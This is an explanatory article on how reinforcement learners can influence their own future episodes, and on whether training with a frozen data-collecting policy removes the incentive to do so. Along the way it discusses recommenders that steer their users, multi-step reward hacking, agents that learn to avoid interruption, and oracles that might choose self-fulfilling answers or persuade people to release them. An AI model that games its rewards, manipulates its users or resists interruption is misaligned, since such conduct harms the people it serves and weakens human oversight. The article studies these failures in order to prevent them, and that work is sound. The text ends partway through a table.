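# Offline and fixed-behavior-policy reinforcement learning as a way to stop a learner from influencing its own future episodes

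## What is cross-episode influence, and how does a learner come to exploit it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by rewarding good outcomes. The program usually generates its own training data by acting and recording how its surroundings respond, whereas a program that learns to label photographs usually uses a collection that people assembled beforehand. A reinforcement learner's behavior can therefore change what it later learns from. For example, a news recommender can shift its readers' tastes or drive some readers away, and a program that operates a phone can leave behind files that affect its next task. When such changes make later tasks easier, training may reward the program for causing them, even though its designers only wanted it to do each task well.

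One way to break this loop is to train the program on old logs or on data that a different, fixed decision rule gathered. How much this helps depends on two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the program can influence its future data at all, and whether training rewards it for doing so.

### The training loop

The program that makes the decisions is the *agent*. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. Many tasks divide into *episodes*. As Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an episode runs until the environment reaches an end state, and then a new one starts from a newly drawn initial state. A game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot can be an episode.

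Agents usually do not maximize the next reward alone. They maximize the *return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps from now is worth about 0.86 today. At $\gamma = 0$, only the present reward counts, and the learner is called *myopic*. Designers sometimes want this. For instance, *MONA* (2025) proposes short-sighted training as a guard against multi-step reward hacking, in which a learner takes several steps to set up a strategy that collects reward without doing what the designers intended. The experiments below show that a myopic learner sometimes still gives up reward now to make later episodes easier, even though it should have no reason to do so when later rewards carry no weight.

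*Policy-gradient* methods, of which REINFORCE is the simplest, adjust the policy directly, making an action more or less likely depending on the reward that followed it. *Q-learning* instead estimates a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking that action there, and prefers the action with the highest estimate. When $\gamma = 0$, the Q-value is only the expected immediate reward. Q-learners commonly explore with an *ε-greedy* rule, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

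The policy that gathers the training data is the *behavior policy*. REINFORCE is *on-policy*, so its behavior policy is the current version of the policy being trained. Q-learning is *off-policy*, so it can learn from actions chosen by an older policy or a human demonstrator. *Offline* learning uses a fixed dataset with no new interaction. In the usual training loop, though, even an off-policy learner gathers most of its own data, and each update changes the policy that gathers the next batch.

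Formal descriptions tend to keep the consequences of an action inside its episode. *Poly-EPO* (2026), which concerns the training of language models that reason, gives the standard objective. Written out as a sum, the quantity to maximize is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x \mathcal{D}(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The training procedure draws a prompt $x$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, has the model with parameters $\theta$ produce an answer $y$, and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average reward. The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ does not depend on $\theta$, so nothing the model writes can change which prompt comes next. Engineers often treat online advertising in a similar way, as what Murphy calls a contextual bandit, where the choice of ad affects whether this visitor clicks but not which visitor arrives next.

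*Cross-episode influence* occurs when that assumption fails and the learner's behavior in one episode affects the data or rewards of later ones. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes a system where this can happen, which trains agents to operate phones. Fully wiping a phone takes several minutes, too long to do after every episode at scale, so the system just returns to the home screen. Changes to the file system or clipboard can survive into the next episode, and resetting a phone does not delete a social media post. The designers welcome some of this carryover as noise that makes the agent more robust, but they still do occasional full resets because accumulated state could make a limited set of tasks trivial. So earlier behavior can make later tasks easier, but whether an agent would learn to leave such help behind on purpose depends on the learning algorithm.

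### Changing the users instead of predicting them

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike named the general phenomenon and ran the founding experiments on it in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had presented the idea at a 2019 workshop, in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in the distribution of a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behavior. A crash-prediction system trained on summer roads faces an ordinary distributional shift when it snows, because winter would have come whatever the system did.

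The main example is a content recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its accuracy by getting better at prediction or by changing who its users are. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. If the readers who remain click more predictably, accuracy rises without the recommender having learned anything. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, a change in which inputs occur. The recommender may also change what a given reader wants, which is *concept shift*. Experiments on fake news have found that seeing a false story once makes people rate it as more accurate afterwards, so showing readers a topic can plausibly create some of the interest that the recommender then predicts.

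Designers can want shifts of this kind. A collision alarm that works well makes the driver brake, which makes its own prediction false. In most reinforcement learning, the purpose is to move the world into a better state. The recommender is a problem because its designers set accurate prediction as the goal without ruling out a way of achieving it that they would have rejected had they thought of it.

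Krueger and colleagues therefore focus on incentives, and define four terms for them. An incentive for some behavior is *present* to the extent that the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behavior at a rate above chance, given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, if some types of user are easier to predict than others, the incentive to drive the less predictable ones away is present whatever algorithm the company uses. A myopic algorithm may keep it hidden. A more far-sighted one may reveal it and still not pursue it, perhaps because working out which articles repel which users is too hard.

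Hiding an incentive is weaker than forbidding the behavior. A recommender with no incentive to change people's opinions may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues think this is often preferable to giving the system an incentive to *preserve* opinions, which would give it a reason to keep people from good arguments. They also describe offline training as a common way to hide these incentives, but a potentially brittle one if practitioners do not know what could bring the incentives back.

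### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

An observer can't easily tell whether an incentive is hidden from a learner or merely difficult to act on. To avoid this problem, Krueger and colleagues used environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on a piece of code.

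The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the classic game in which each player does better by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the other player is the agent itself, one step earlier. The reward depends on the present action and the previous one:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
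| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent an extra 1/2 on the current step, whatever it did on the previous one, while cooperating adds 1 to the reward on the next step. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. The agent cannot observe its previous action, and the experimenters set its discount factor to 0, so it is supposed to optimize only the present reward. The intended behavior is therefore to defect. Cooperation represents the unwanted behavior of giving up performance now to face a more favorable situation later.

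Plain REINFORCE agents passed the test. They learned to defect, and the reason takes only a line of algebra. Let $p$ be the agent's probability of cooperating. REINFORCE moves the policy parameter $\theta$ by the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of whichever action the agent took. If the agent cooperated on the previous step, its present reward includes a bonus of 1 whichever action it takes now. The average effect of that bonus on the update is

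$$p \, \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta} + (1-p) \, \frac{\partial \log (1-p)}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta} = 0.$$

The bonus makes the updates noisier but does not push them in either direction. This leaves only the 1/2 in reward that the agent loses at the present step by cooperating, which pushes $p$ down. The agent can influence its future reward here, but its training never gives it credit for doing so.

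Krueger and colleagues then added a second layer of learning to the same agents, called *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval of T learning steps, it ranks the learners, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. Engineers use it to tune those settings automatically, but the copying also transfers the policies. The experimenters ranked the agents by their reward on the last step of the interval and did not change the reward table or the discount factor. Many of the agents now cooperated. The effect needed large populations (they tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and short intervals, which provide more agents to select from and more frequent selection.

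A similar thing happened in a test without reinforcement learning. A program had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one, the other would stop varying on the next round and become trivial to predict. A guess of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error on that number, so here too the program would do worse now to do better later. Predictors trained with ordinary gradient descent kept guessing zero, but with population-based training added, they often guessed above 0.5.

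Cooperation appeared even when the outer layer selected agents after a single step of learning. When selection comes after several steps, an agent may already have collected the benefit of its earlier cooperation, but this can't explain the single-step result. Krueger and colleagues propose that the explanation is correlation between a policy's present and past behavior. A policy that cooperates now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its present reward probably includes the bonus. Population-based training ranks entire policies by that reward, so the bonus affects the ranking, whereas it cancels out in REINFORCE.

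They give a small example in which five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting. On the next step it earns 1/2, because its previous action was to cooperate, and the selection step replaces a second agent with a copy of it. One step later the copy earns 1/2 for the same reason, while the original defector, whose previous action was to defect, earns −1/2, the lowest reward in the group. The next copy therefore replaces a defector rather than one of the three remaining cooperators, so defection persists but does not spread further.

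Two further experiments tested the explanations separately. The first replaced population-based training with a far-sighted REINFORCE layer that maximized the reward summed over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the horizon alone is responsible. The second isolated correlation by removing the outer layer and training a single Q-learning agent with $\gamma = 0$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

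In 10 of 30 runs, the myopic Q-learner learned to cooperate most of the time, typically on 80 to 90% of steps, and the behavior persisted when runs were extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But the experimenters had planted one artificial memory in which the agent had defected after defecting and received −1/2, and had fixed the initial state as if it had just cooperated. Without an initialization of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee myopic behavior, but it gives little evidence of how often an ordinary Q-learner would behave non-myopically.

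The agent estimates the value of each action by averaging all the rewards it has received after taking that action. If its previous action had been equally often defect and cooperate, those averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and it would defect. But its own policy determines what the previous action was. While it favors cooperation, it collects many rewards for cooperating, nearly all of them 0, and while it favors defection, it collects many rewards for defecting, nearly all of them −1/2. Averaged over both kinds of stretch, the estimates for the two actions are about equal. Random defections during a cooperative stretch earn 1/2 and gradually raise the estimate for defecting until the agent switches to it. A run of −1/2 rewards then lowers that estimate again. In the cooperating runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07.

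In the other runs the agent settled on defection, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. With an ε of 0.1, a steady defector still cooperates on about one step in twenty, so defecting brings it 0.95 × (−1/2) + 0.05 × (1/2) = −0.45 on average. In both failing and passing runs, the estimates are accurate averages of what the agent experienced. But they are poor guides to what an action causes, because the agent's present action is correlated with its last one.

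Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender to see whether the same thing could happen in a setting closer to an application. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the program picks an article to show at the top and the user clicks on something. The simulation is designed so that the user's interest in the top article's topic then goes up, and the loyalty of that type of user changes in proportion to their interest in that topic. The audience drifts under every learning method, usually collapsing to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The experiment therefore tests whether the learning method changes the amount of drift, not whether recommenders cause it.

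Across 20 paired trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than the baseline. Their user base and their users' interests also shifted faster, and interests moved further overall. A better recommender might move its audience more simply by being better, so comparing recommenders at equal accuracy is more informative. Below 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less drift than the baseline. Above that it caused more, which suggests that only fairly capable learners benefited from the incentive. The pattern depended on a roughly even initial audience and on users' loyalty changing faster than their interests. Krueger and colleagues also tested another remedy, rotating learners among copies of the environment. It brought cooperation down to near-baseline levels in most of the unit tests but did not noticeably reduce the drift in this experiment.

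### Which stretch of time does training act on?

The designers of the prisoner's dilemma set the discount factor to 0 because they meant each step to be a separate unit. Population-based training defeated that intention even though nobody changed the objective. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on AI systems that might fake good behavior during training distinguishes two kinds of episode. The *intuitive episode* is the natural-seeming unit that designers choose to call an episode and reward at the end, such as a game or a chat. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time that training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, no update can have depended on anything that happened after July 1, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months. It may be far shorter, and it may not match the unit the designers had in mind.

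Carlsmith gives an example with larger stakes than the table above. Each day an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent, and the designers treat each day as an episode. If training pushes the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. He thinks plain policy-gradient methods learn to take the 1, but he is still somewhat confused about why. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether yesterday's agent gave it anything and thinks the odds are even. It expects 5 from giving and 6 from taking. On a day that began with a gift, it receives 10 if it gives and 11 if it takes, far more than it expected either way, so training might strengthen whatever tendency produced the gift.

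The algebra above resolves Carlsmith's concern for a simple policy gradient that learns from its own fresh actions. The gift raises today's reward by the same amount whichever action the agent takes, so its effects on the update cancel on average. Carlsmith's caution is still sensible, because the cancellation is specific to this kind of update. It fails for Q-learning in the special case that Krueger and colleagues found, and for selection among whole policies.

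Carlsmith gives other cases where the two kinds of episode differ. In language model pretraining, each prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a natural choice of episode. As he understands it, the standard architecture also gives the model an incentive to do computation at one token that helps with later ones, so the incentives extend beyond that episode. In a hypothetical case, developers train 1,000 agents on the video game StarCraft for 100 games each and keep whichever does best in the last game. An agent that gave up reward in early games to play better in the hundredth would have an advantage, even if the updates within each game were perfectly myopic. Researchers who try many learning algorithms and keep the ones that work are running a loose version of the same process. Carlsmith expects most such outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent,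 which seems reasonable for the researchers' case, but in the experiments with population-based training, the outer loop was strong enough to reverse the effect of the inner one.

A commenter on Carlsmith's post objects that the incentivized episode is a confused concept. Carlsmith's definition is meant to guarantee that training does not directly pressure a model to care about anything beyond the episode. The commenter replies that the definition only establishes which events do the incentivizing, and that what they incentivize is an open question. For example, developers could reward a model during a ten-minute episode for behavior that indicates concern about next year. With good enough interpretability tools, they could reward the concern itself. Every reward would fall within the ten minutes, but it would be odd to say that training was not directly pressuring the model to care about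 the longer term. The commenter suspects that less contrived versions of this are common, because a goal that extends past the episode need only correlate with doing well inside it.

Carlsmith anticipated part of this. He discusses a company that gives a model short-term reward for actions that look likely to bring long-term profit, and agrees it is natural to say that training "directly pressures" the model toward the long-term goal. He still considers the goal beyond-episode, because the profits themselves never affect the updates. He also grants that a model given ten minutes to collect gold coins might come to want gold coins for all time, rather than just for those ten minutes, because both goals would earn it the same reward.

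The objection is right about goals, but one can still examine a training setup and work out which later rewards can feed back into the updates, and through what channel. In the prisoner's dilemma, the channel was the bonus from the previous step, which plain REINFORCE cancels and population-based training does not. Closing every such channel would stop later episodes from rewarding an agent for what it did in earlier ones, though the agent could still acquire long-range goals in some other way.

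## What does freezing the data-collecting policy remove?

A later episode can reward an agent for its earlier behavior only if that behavior affected the later episode. Setting the discount factor to 0 leaves this effect in place and relies on the learning algorithm to ignore it. Freezing the behavior policy removes the effect, at least during training. The people, tasks and leftover files that turn up next still depend on the behavior policy's actions, but not on the learner's.

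### Four sources of training data

Whether a training setup stops a learner from influencing its own future episodes depends on which policy chooses the actions in its data. Besides on-policy and offline learning, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a classic form of off-policy learning. Each successive version of the policy adds its experience to a growing store, called the *replay buffer*, and the learner trains on the whole store.

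In a fourth arrangement, a frozen policy keeps serving users or doing tasks while the learner trains on the fresh data without acting. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), which studies prediction models that change what they predict, describes something close to this. It separates *public* updates, which are deployed and shift the data, from *private* ones, which engineers make internally. A company that makes many private updates between releases has a frozen collector during each interval.

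| Set-up | Whose actions fill the data | Can an update to the learner change its later data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-policy learning | The current learner's | Yes, from the next batch on |
| Replay of the learner's own data | The current learner's and its older versions' | Yes, diluted by older data |
| Frozen policy gathering live data | A fixed policy's | No |
| Static log | Those of past policies or people | No |

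Earlier versions of the learner filled its replay buffer, and the current version is still adding to it, so the buffer is not a static log. The Q-learner that sometimes settled on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma used an off-policy method, but it learned from its own history. An engineer therefore can't tell whether a learner can influence its data just from knowing that its algorithm is off-policy.

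A frozen policy that gathers live data captures changes such as a new season or a shift in the news, which a static log cannot do. It can also keep changing its surroundings. If a frozen recommender favors inflammatory articles, moderate readers will keep leaving while the learner trains, but what the learner has learned does not affect the rate at which they leave.

### Learning and steering

The usual training objective averages reward over a fixed distribution of starting situations. When the learner can influence which situations come up, that distribution depends on the learner's parameters $\theta$ as well:

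$$J(\theta) = \sum_x \mathcal{D}_\theta(x)\, f_\theta(x).$$

Here $x$ is everything the designers take as given at the start of an episode, such as which reader arrives or which files are on the phone, and $f_\theta(x)$ is the average reward the policy earns in an episode that starts from $x$. By the product rule,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_x \mathcal{D}_\theta(x)\, \nabla f_\theta(x)}_{\text{learning}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_x f_\theta(x)\, \nabla \mathcal{D}_\theta(x)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

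The learning term is the improvement available from doing better on episodes as they are now, and the steering term is the improvement available from making high-reward episodes more common. The labels come from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who divide a prediction model's error in a similar way. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) derives the same two terms by treating the model's parameters and the parameters that influence the data as separate variables, differentiating with respect to each, and then setting the two variables equal.

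Ordinary training on live data computes only the learning term. Computing the steering term would require knowing how the world would respond to a slightly different policy, which designers seldom know. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) tries to include the steering term and has to estimate the world's response along the way. A far-sighted reinforcement learner avoids this difficulty if its designers treat the whole stream of users as one long episode, because later users' rewards then count toward its return.

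Leaving out the steering term does not stop a model's predictions from changing the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that predicts the fastest way home from a concert. If enough drivers follow it, the recommended road fills up and is no longer the fastest. Engineers can retrain the app on the new traffic, but each update will also send drivers somewhere else, even though nothing in the training rewards the app for moving traffic.

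Now let a frozen policy with parameters $\phi$ gather the data. The objective becomes

$$J_\phi(\theta) = \sum_x \mathcal{D}_\phi(x)\, f_\theta(x).$$

Since $\mathcal{D}_\phi$ does not depend on $\theta$, its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero, so the steering term is also zero, rather than a nonzero term that the algorithm ignores. The next batch also comes from the frozen policy's episodes, regardless of the last update.

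Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a number $\epsilon$ to measure how strongly data respond to a model. The distance between the data distributions that two models produce is at most $\epsilon$ times the distance between the models' parameters. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the problem is an ordinary static one. A frozen collector makes $\epsilon$ zero for the training data, but it does not change how people will respond once the company releases the trained policy.

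### The prisoner's dilemma on another policy's data

Both terms are easy to compute in the game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Let $c$ be the learner's probability of cooperating now, and $q$ the probability that the previous move was to cooperate. The rewards in that game average out to

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

When the agent plays against its own past, $q$ settles at $c$. The gradient with respect to $c$ then has a learning term of −1/2, because cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2, and a steering term of +1, because cooperating improves the next situation by 1. An agent that followed the full gradient would therefore cooperate. Plain REINFORCE defects because its updates include only the learning term.

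If the frozen policy cooperates with probability $p$, then $q$ stays fixed at $p$. The steering term disappears, so even an algorithm that followed the full gradient perfectly would defect.

The same data also repair the Q-learner. Suppose the frozen policy chooses each move independently, as if by tossing a weighted coin. Then a fraction $p$ of the learner's examples of each action come after a cooperative move, and the myopic Q-values are

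$$Q(\text{defect}) = p \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-p)\cdot\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = p - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

$$Q(\text{cooperate}) = p \cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = p - 1.$$

The estimated value of defecting is 1/2 higher than that of cooperating for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. (At 0 or 1, one of the two actions never appears in the data, so the learner cannot estimate its value.) A more cooperative collector raises both estimates equally, so the gap stays the same. At $p = 0.9$, for example, the estimates are 0.4 for defecting and −0.1 for cooperating. In the cooperating Q-learners that Krueger and colleagues observed, the two estimates were about equal, because defections tended to follow other defections.

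A finite dataset adds some noise. With 100 independent examples of each action, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of at most about 0.07, so a gap of 0.5 is easy to detect. In a real application, the immediate reward lost by steering could be much smaller relative to the noise, and a learner might then choose the wrong action by chance. But that choice would not change the data, so it would not reinforce the mistake.

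### What a myopic policy gradient gains

Plain REINFORCE already defects in this game, but a frozen collector also prevents the learner from accidentally changing its future training data. A myopic recommender that earns nothing for driving readers away may still do so, and then it trains on whoever is left. If the collector is frozen, the recommender's updates cannot change its audience until it goes live.

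A frozen collector also makes the result depend less on the choice of algorithm. Population-based training brought cooperation back without computing a steering term. If the experimenters had ranked the same policies on a frozen policy's data, every candidate would have faced the same $q$, and the ranking would have favored those that defected most. Krueger and colleagues point out that practitioners often hide incentives when they could try to remove them. Myopic training hides the incentive to steer, while a frozen collector removes it from the training objective, so a later change to the optimizer can't reveal it as long as all the scoring uses frozen data.

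Freezing the data-collecting policy complicates policy gradient methods, which normally need actions drawn from the policy they are improving. Engineers have to correct for the difference, for example by weighting each action by its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the frozen one. In the prisoner's dilemma with an independent collector, these weights preserve the cancellation that kept REINFORCE myopic, but they grow large and unreliable when the two policies differ a lot.

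### Two places to cut the path

Causal influence diagrams express the same idea without calculus, using arrows from each variable to those it directly affects. One variable is the decision, and one or more are utilities, the quantities that the decision-maker tries to maximize. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves a criterion for diagrams with a single decision: an incentive to control a variable X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. In one of its examples, there can be an incentive to control a test result or class attendance, but not a student's illness, because no such path goes through the illness.

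A path that meets the criterion shows only that an incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* (2021) completes a proof of this kind by constructing an example for any such path. Every variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is zero, so the utility equals the decision. Choosing 1 then earns 1, but only because X passes the 1 along. In another model with the same arrows, X might barely matter. If there is no such path, no model that fits the diagram can contain the incentive.

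In a recommender, the learner's policy is the decision, tomorrow's readers are X, and the reward counted in training is the utility. On live data, the policy affects today's articles, which affect tomorrow's readers, who affect the reward. Designers can cut this path at either end. Myopic training cuts the link between tomorrow's readers and the reward that today's decision is trained to maximize. *MONA* proves the corresponding result for its own myopic agent, which has an incentive to control the present state and rewards but not later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control them all. Freezing the data-collecting policy cuts the link between the learner's policy and today's articles, because a different policy chooses them.

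The two cuts can fail for different reasons. Cutting a path in the diagram can fail because the diagram shows what the designers intend training to maximize, and the algorithm may maximize something slightly different. In the prisoner's dilemma, a discount factor of 0 cut the path in the diagram, but the Q-learner sometimes cooperated anyway. Freezing the collector depends less on the details of the algorithm and more on whether the learner's outputs reach nobody during training. Neither cut guarantees good behavior. *MONA* notes that a model trained with its method could still carry out reward hacks because of a character it acquired elsewhere, even if the reinforcement learning does not encourage them.

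### Interruptions and unread answers

The idea of preventing a prediction from affecting the events it concerns is much older than modern machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. AI safety researchers arrived at related ideas while working on two other problems.

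The first problem was how to switch off a learning agent without teaching it to avoid being switched off. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch them from outside, which is more important. It often rains, and then a human shuts the robot down and carries it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it has a reason to stay indoors. Instead, Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's behavior policy and using a learning rule that doesn't depend on which policy chose the actions.

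Q-learning has such a rule. After an action that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it moves its estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which uses the best available next action, whatever the agent actually does next. Sarsa, a similar on-policy method, uses $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent really takes, including any action that the human forces on it. Orseau and Armstrong give a small example in which the difference matters. With a discount factor of 0.5, one course of action is worth 2 if nobody interrupts it, and at most 1.75 if interruptions happen at least half the time. A duller alternative that avoids interruptions is worth 1.8. Sarsa learns to choose the duller option, while Q-learning learns values as if nobody would ever interrupt again. Orseau and Armstrong also show that Sarsa can do the same if, after an interruption, it updates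 with an action drawn from its own uninterrupted policy in place of the forced one.

Their proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the human cannot interrupt it every time from the start, but the probability of interruption can rise gradually toward 1. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the problem to several agents and also describes off-policy methods as good candidates for safe interruptibility.

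Off-policy methods are not always safer. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists Q-learning as safely interruptible and policy gradients as not, but in the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the plain policy gradient passed and Q-learning sometimes failed. The rankings differ because Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning assumes that the agent can see the current state. In the prisoner's dilemma, that state is the agent's previous move, which is hidden from it. If the agent could see that move, it would compare the two actions separately after each kind of previous move, and defecting would score higher in both cases. Q-learning's rule removes the influence of the agent's next action from its estimates, but not the influence of a hidden previous action. A frozen collector that acts independently of its previous moves removes that influence, because the previous action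 is then equally likely to be cooperative whichever action comes next.

The second problem was how to get honest predictions from an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle that earns reward for accurate predictions could choose answers that make themselves come true, or that persuade people to let it out of confinement. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding it only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, an *erasure* occurs: the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. If $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ the oracle's answer and $E$ an erasure, then

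$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E).$$

Nobody sees the oracle's answer in these cases, so the answer doesn't affect the expected outcome. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what would happen if its answer stayed secret.

One experiment tested this with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction is published, investors and customers react to it, and the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the network publishes a prediction of 6. For its published prediction to be correct, the network would have to predict 10.5. Trained only on erasures, the episodes in which nobody sees its prediction, the network learned the undisturbed profits almost perfectly, but its published predictions were still wrong. A policy trained on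 data from a frozen collector has a similar problem, because releasing the policy may change the world it was trained to fit.

This kind of oracle acts in the world only in episodes where it receives no reward, whereas a learner whose data-collecting policy is frozen does not act at all during training. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the erasures hypothetical, so they happen only in the oracle's planning model.

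Discussions of offline training came to similar conclusions a few years later. Krueger and colleagues called it "potentially brittle" in 2020. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper on documenting reinforcement learning systems, is more positive. It distinguishes three kinds of feedback, which can be illustrated with a thermostat. A thermostat switches the heating on and off in response to the temperature (control feedback). A smart thermostat also adjusts its own rule by trial and error (behavioral feedback). Over the years, households may change their idea of a comfortable temperature (exogenous feedback).

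Offline learning removes the behavioral feedback. Gilbert and colleagues argue that this makes a policy less prone to reward hacking, and that auditors can judge how much hacking is possible by examining the dataset. They also warn that a policy that cannot learn from new experience is more vulnerable to changes in the world, and recommend continued monitoring for mismatches between the old data and current conditions. They offer no experiment to support the claim about reward hacking. The claim is plausible for hacks that a learner must discover by exploring, but less so for hacks already in the dataset.

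### When the cut holds

The calculation for the prisoner's dilemma assumed that the collector chooses its actions independently of any hidden variable that affects the reward. People and companies rarely do. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes airline records in which prices and ticket sales both rise during the holidays. A learner that does not know about the holidays may infer that higher prices sell more tickets. Freezing the dataset does not help, because the misleading pattern is already in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the hidden variable is the previous move, so a frozen collector whose choices depend on its previous move could make cooperation look better than it is.

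Episodes also have to be kept separate, both in the scoring and in the world. Suppose the designers score each move by its discounted return instead of only its immediate reward. Cooperating then loses 1/2 now and gains $\gamma$ from the next step, so for any $\gamma$ above 1/2, cooperation scores higher even on data from the coin-tossing collector. Freezing the collector stops the learner from changing its data, but it does not make the learner ignore later rewards.

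The learner's outputs must not reach the collector's episodes through the outside world. Suppose a news site trains a learner on the 5% of its traffic that a frozen policy serves, while the learner's newest version serves everyone else. Writers will adapt to what the newest version promotes, and their articles will turn up in the frozen policy's data too. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of a similar leak between oracles. If people respond to the erasure of one oracle's answer by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first oracle's best answer may take the second one's influence into account.

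Choosing among policies after training can also undo the benefit. If engineers train twenty policies on the same log, release each for a month and keep the one that earns the most in its final week, a policy that drives away unpredictable readers in the first three weeks has an advantage. Engineers could avoid this by comparing the candidates on held-out data from the frozen policy, but they would learn less about how the candidates perform in use.

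Finally, the frozen policy has to remain the one that collects the data. Once the trained policy takes over, its behavior determines which episodes the next round of training contains.

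## Can frozen data still reward actions that pay off in later episodes?

A learner cannot change data that a frozen policy gathered, but training on those data can still reward it for actions that pay off in later episodes. This can happen when the log combines data from policies whose own earlier actions had put them in different situations, or when value estimates include rewards from after an episode ends. It can also happen when the learner trains on sequences that span several episodes, or when engineers choose among finished policies by testing them on live users. Each of these problems has a fix, but some fixes are partial and one can create a different problem.

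### Logs that pool several policies

In the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. A myopic learner defects if its data come from a policy that chooses each move independently. Company logs rarely meet this condition. They often hold data from several versions of a system, each of which ran for a while in conditions it had helped to create.

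Suppose the log leaves out the previous move. Let $q$ be the chance that the previous move was to cooperate when the present move is to cooperate, and $r$ the chance that it was to cooperate when the present move is to defect. The learner's average rewards are then

$$Q(\text{cooperate}) = q - 1, \qquad Q(\text{defect}) = r - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

so it prefers to cooperate when $q - r$ is more than 1/2.

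If the moves are independent, $q$ equals $r$ and the learner defects. The outcome can change if the log contains equal amounts of data from two frozen policies, each of which played a long run against its own past moves:

| How often the two policies cooperate | $q$ | $r$ | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Learner's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | Cooperate |
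| 90% and 10% | 0.82 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.32 | Cooperate |
| 80% and 20% | 0.68 | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.18 | Defect |

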